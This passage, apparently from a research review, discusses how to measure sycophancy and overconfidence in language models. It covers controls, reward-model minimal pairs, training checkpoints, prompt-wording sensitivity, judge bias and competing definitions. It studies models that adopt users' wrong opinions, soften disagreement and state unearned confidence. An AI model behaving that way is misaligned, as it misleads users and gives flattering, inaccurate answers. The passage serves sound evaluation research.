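Results also depend on how often the simulated users are right. If they are right 80% of the time, the model's overall accuracy is 79% and its average confidence is 90%, a gap of 11 points. The model then looks better calibrated than it does with no user opinion, because deferring to a mostly reliable user raises its accuracy. Results for correct and incorrect user opinions therefore need separate columns.

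The wrong opinion could have changed the model's wording even though the hedging row shows no effect. Suppose the model hedges 10% of the 450 answers that side with the user, 30% of the 500 that correctly contradict the user and 10% of the remaining 50. That makes 200 hedged answers, or 20% overall. If the model hedged only 12% of its answers to those same 500 questions when the user gave no opinion, it has softened its disagreement. Comparing the same questions matters because a model probably resists the user most often on questions it finds easy.

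The last row shows that the model also gives less consistent answers when the prompt includes a wrong opinion (66% against 82%). It states slightly more confidence in them, so its stated confidence doesn't reveal the inconsistency. The samples drawn without an opinion also measure prior doubt, as in MUSE, so the experimenter can compare how often the model defers on questions it had found easy and on those it had found hard.

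A real test needs three more versions to rule out other explanations:

- A third person holds the wrong opinion, as in BASIL. If Emma's view lowers accuracy as much as the user's does, the model is deferring to claims in general.
- The prompt mentions Sydney without endorsing it. Some of the shift may come from the mention alone.
- The user writes in an assertive or a tentative manner about something unrelated to the question. This carries no evidence about Australia, so a change in the model's confidence would suggest that it mirrors the user.

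The test also needs enough questions to detect small changes in confidence. If the change in stated confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, the standard error is 0.6 points with 1,000 questions and 2 points with 100. A 100-question test could detect the 20-point loss of accuracy but might miss the 3-point rise in confidence.

### Adding the reward and the training stages

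The test so far measures the behaviour of a finished model. To connect that behaviour to training for approval, the experimenter also needs to know which answers the reward model scores highly and how the language model changed when developers trained it on those scores.

The reward model can score minimal pairs directly. The plain statement "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the strengthened "I'm certain the capital is Canberra" and the hedged "I think the capital may be Canberra" differ in length by at most one character, so a preference among them can't be a preference for length. To test for agreement, the experimenter can change the user's opinion in the prompt and keep the reply the same, so its truth and length don't change. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" agrees with a user who thinks the capital is Canberra and contradicts one who thinks it is Sydney.

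| Reply | User says Canberra | User says Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: Canberra | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Hedged: Canberra | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Agreeing with the user raises the plain reply's score by 0.5 and the hedged reply's score by 0.1. Hedging lowers the score by 0.6 when the reply agrees with the user and by 0.2 when it contradicts them. This reward model therefore favours both agreement and unhedged wording. If the hedged contradiction had scored 1.7, the model would have favoured hedged disagreement instead.

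The experimenter should also score replies that name Sydney, because a plain statement may deserve a higher score when it is true but not when it is false. Short templates may not resemble anything the model writes, so some pairs should be edited versions of replies it wrote before preference training.

Finally, the experimenter runs the whole test on checkpoints saved before and after preference training. A third checkpoint, trained from the same starting point but rewarded only for correctness, would show which changes don't require an approval signal. The next table lists the results that would support each of the four hypotheses about the link.

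| Hypothesis | Scores on minimal pairs | Change during preference training |
|---|---|---|
| One approval signal strengthens both | Agreement and unhedged wording each raise the score alone | Deference to wrong users and unhedged wrong answers both rise, the latter even with no opinion in the prompt |
| Confident wording is a way of pleasing | Confident wording scores higher with assertive users than with tentative ones | Wording follows the user's manner more closely |
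| The causes are separate | Agreement raises the score but unhedged wording does not | Deference rises, while overconfidence was there before or rises as much with the correctness reward |
| Pleasing softens disagreement | A hedge raises the score only when the reply contradicts the user | Hedges become more common in contradictions, on the same questions |

Suppose the 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy, measured when the user states no opinion, was already 14 points before preference training, while the share of answers adopting the user's mistake rose from 25% to 45%. Preference training would then have increased sycophancy and left overconfidence nearly unchanged, as the separate-causes hypothesis predicts. If the gap had started at 5 points and confidence had risen without any gain in accuracy, a common signal would be more plausible, provided the minimal pairs also showed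 that each behaviour was rewarded.

Repeating preference training with a penalty for agreeing with users' mistakes would test more directly whether rewarding agreement causes overconfidence. If the model were still as overconfident on prompts that contain no user opinion, rewarding agreement would not be the cause.

### Sensitivity to prompt wording

The same model can look more or less sycophantic depending on how the experimenter phrases the user's opinion. In Bhalla and Gligorić's preference task, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.83 with prompts like "Consider that it's certainly A" and 0.02 with "Isn't it certainly A?" The first phrasing is also a kind of instruction, so part of the difference may be obedience rather than agreement.

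Studies also disagree about how much the user's certainty matters. Sicilia and colleagues found that a wrong suggestion from a user who was "20% sure" reduced accuracy nearly as much as one from a user who was "80% sure". The difference was less than 3 points for every model. De Marez and colleagues had found a much larger difference between "very sure" and "very unsure" users. Models may respond more to words of certainty than to percentages, but the two studies also used different models and questions.

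Atwell and colleagues tested sensitivity to phrasing on Llama 3.2 3B. The total shift was 0.55 with "I believe", 0.48 with "I think" and 1.11 with "I'm pretty sure", but the user had more influence than a third person in every case. The Pander Score also depends on which model writes the prompts. Every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking of flagship models hardly changed, even though their scores span only 27 points. A combined test should therefore use several phrasings, keep each in the same position in the prompt and report the spread of results. A score from one phrasing may be enough to rank models but not to measure how sycophantic any of them is.

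### Marker lists and model judges

Counting words such as "perhaps" and "certainly" is quick and easy to repeat, but it can misclassify them. "You may apply online" gives permission, not doubt, and "I think" can be mere politeness. Word counts also miss confidence conveyed through invented statistics, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, or through a long and orderly explanation.

Language models can judge the whole reply instead, but a judge asked which reply is better may reward the confidence that the test is meant to measure. Ghate and colleagues found that model judges tended to favour confident replies when they had no information about the user. Botas and colleagues asked judges a narrower question, how strongly the reply supports a claim, and compared the results with human ratings. The judges' estimates correlated with the human consensus at 0.77 for replies, and the median difference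 was 15.5 points.

Averaging over 1,000 questions would remove most random error of that size, but not a consistent bias. If judges rate every plain statement as 95% certain and people rate it as 85%, the judges' ratings will rise more than people's when a model drops its hedges. When each judge was used alone, GPT-5.4-mini scored every model 6 to 34 points higher on assigned tasks than Gemini 3 Flash did.

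Botas and colleagues keep a rating only when the two judges are within 20 points of each other, which removes some unreliable ratings. But the replies on which judges disagree may include many ambiguous or oddly hedged ones, so the filter could discard some of the wording that a study of hedging needs. Experimenters can check a judge by giving it the same minimal pairs as the reward model and comparing its ratings with people's. They should also report marker counts and judged confidence side by side. If judged confidence rises while marker counts stay the same, the model may sound more confident in ways that the marker list does not cover.

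### Rival definitions of sycophancy

Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered openly abandoning a correct answer in favour of the user's error. Only 16 covered subtler ways of favouring a user's opinion, such as framing, hedging or leaving out alternatives, and one covered quietly lowering standards to suit the user's supposed abilities. (A paper could count in several categories.)

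Batzner and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and objected that none of the research evaluated how people perceive it. Researchers have since begun to study this. According to Ye and colleagues, Rehani and colleagues (2026) found that perceived sycophancy has three components, which they call uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and that people dislike them to different degrees.

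Differences in definition may explain why two benchmarks ranked Google's Gemini at opposite ends, but the choice of models could also have contributed. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues), which ranked Gemini most sycophantic, compared Gemini 1.5 Pro with only two other assistants, ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. To compare the definitions fairly, researchers would need to run both benchmarks on the same versions of the same models.

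Definitions of sycophancy that include hedging cause the most trouble when studying its link with overconfidence. The ELEPHANT benchmark counts indirectness as a form of social sycophancy, so a reply that gently contradicts the user can raise the score. In a test of factual agreement, "I think it may be Canberra" counts as resisting a user who says Australia's capital is Sydney. Under the broader definition, a model that hedges more will tend to look more sycophantic, so sycophancy and confident wording will seem opposed simply because of how the benchmark scores them. An experimenter can avoid this by reporting agreement, hedging and praise separately and combining them, if at all, only after testing how they relate.
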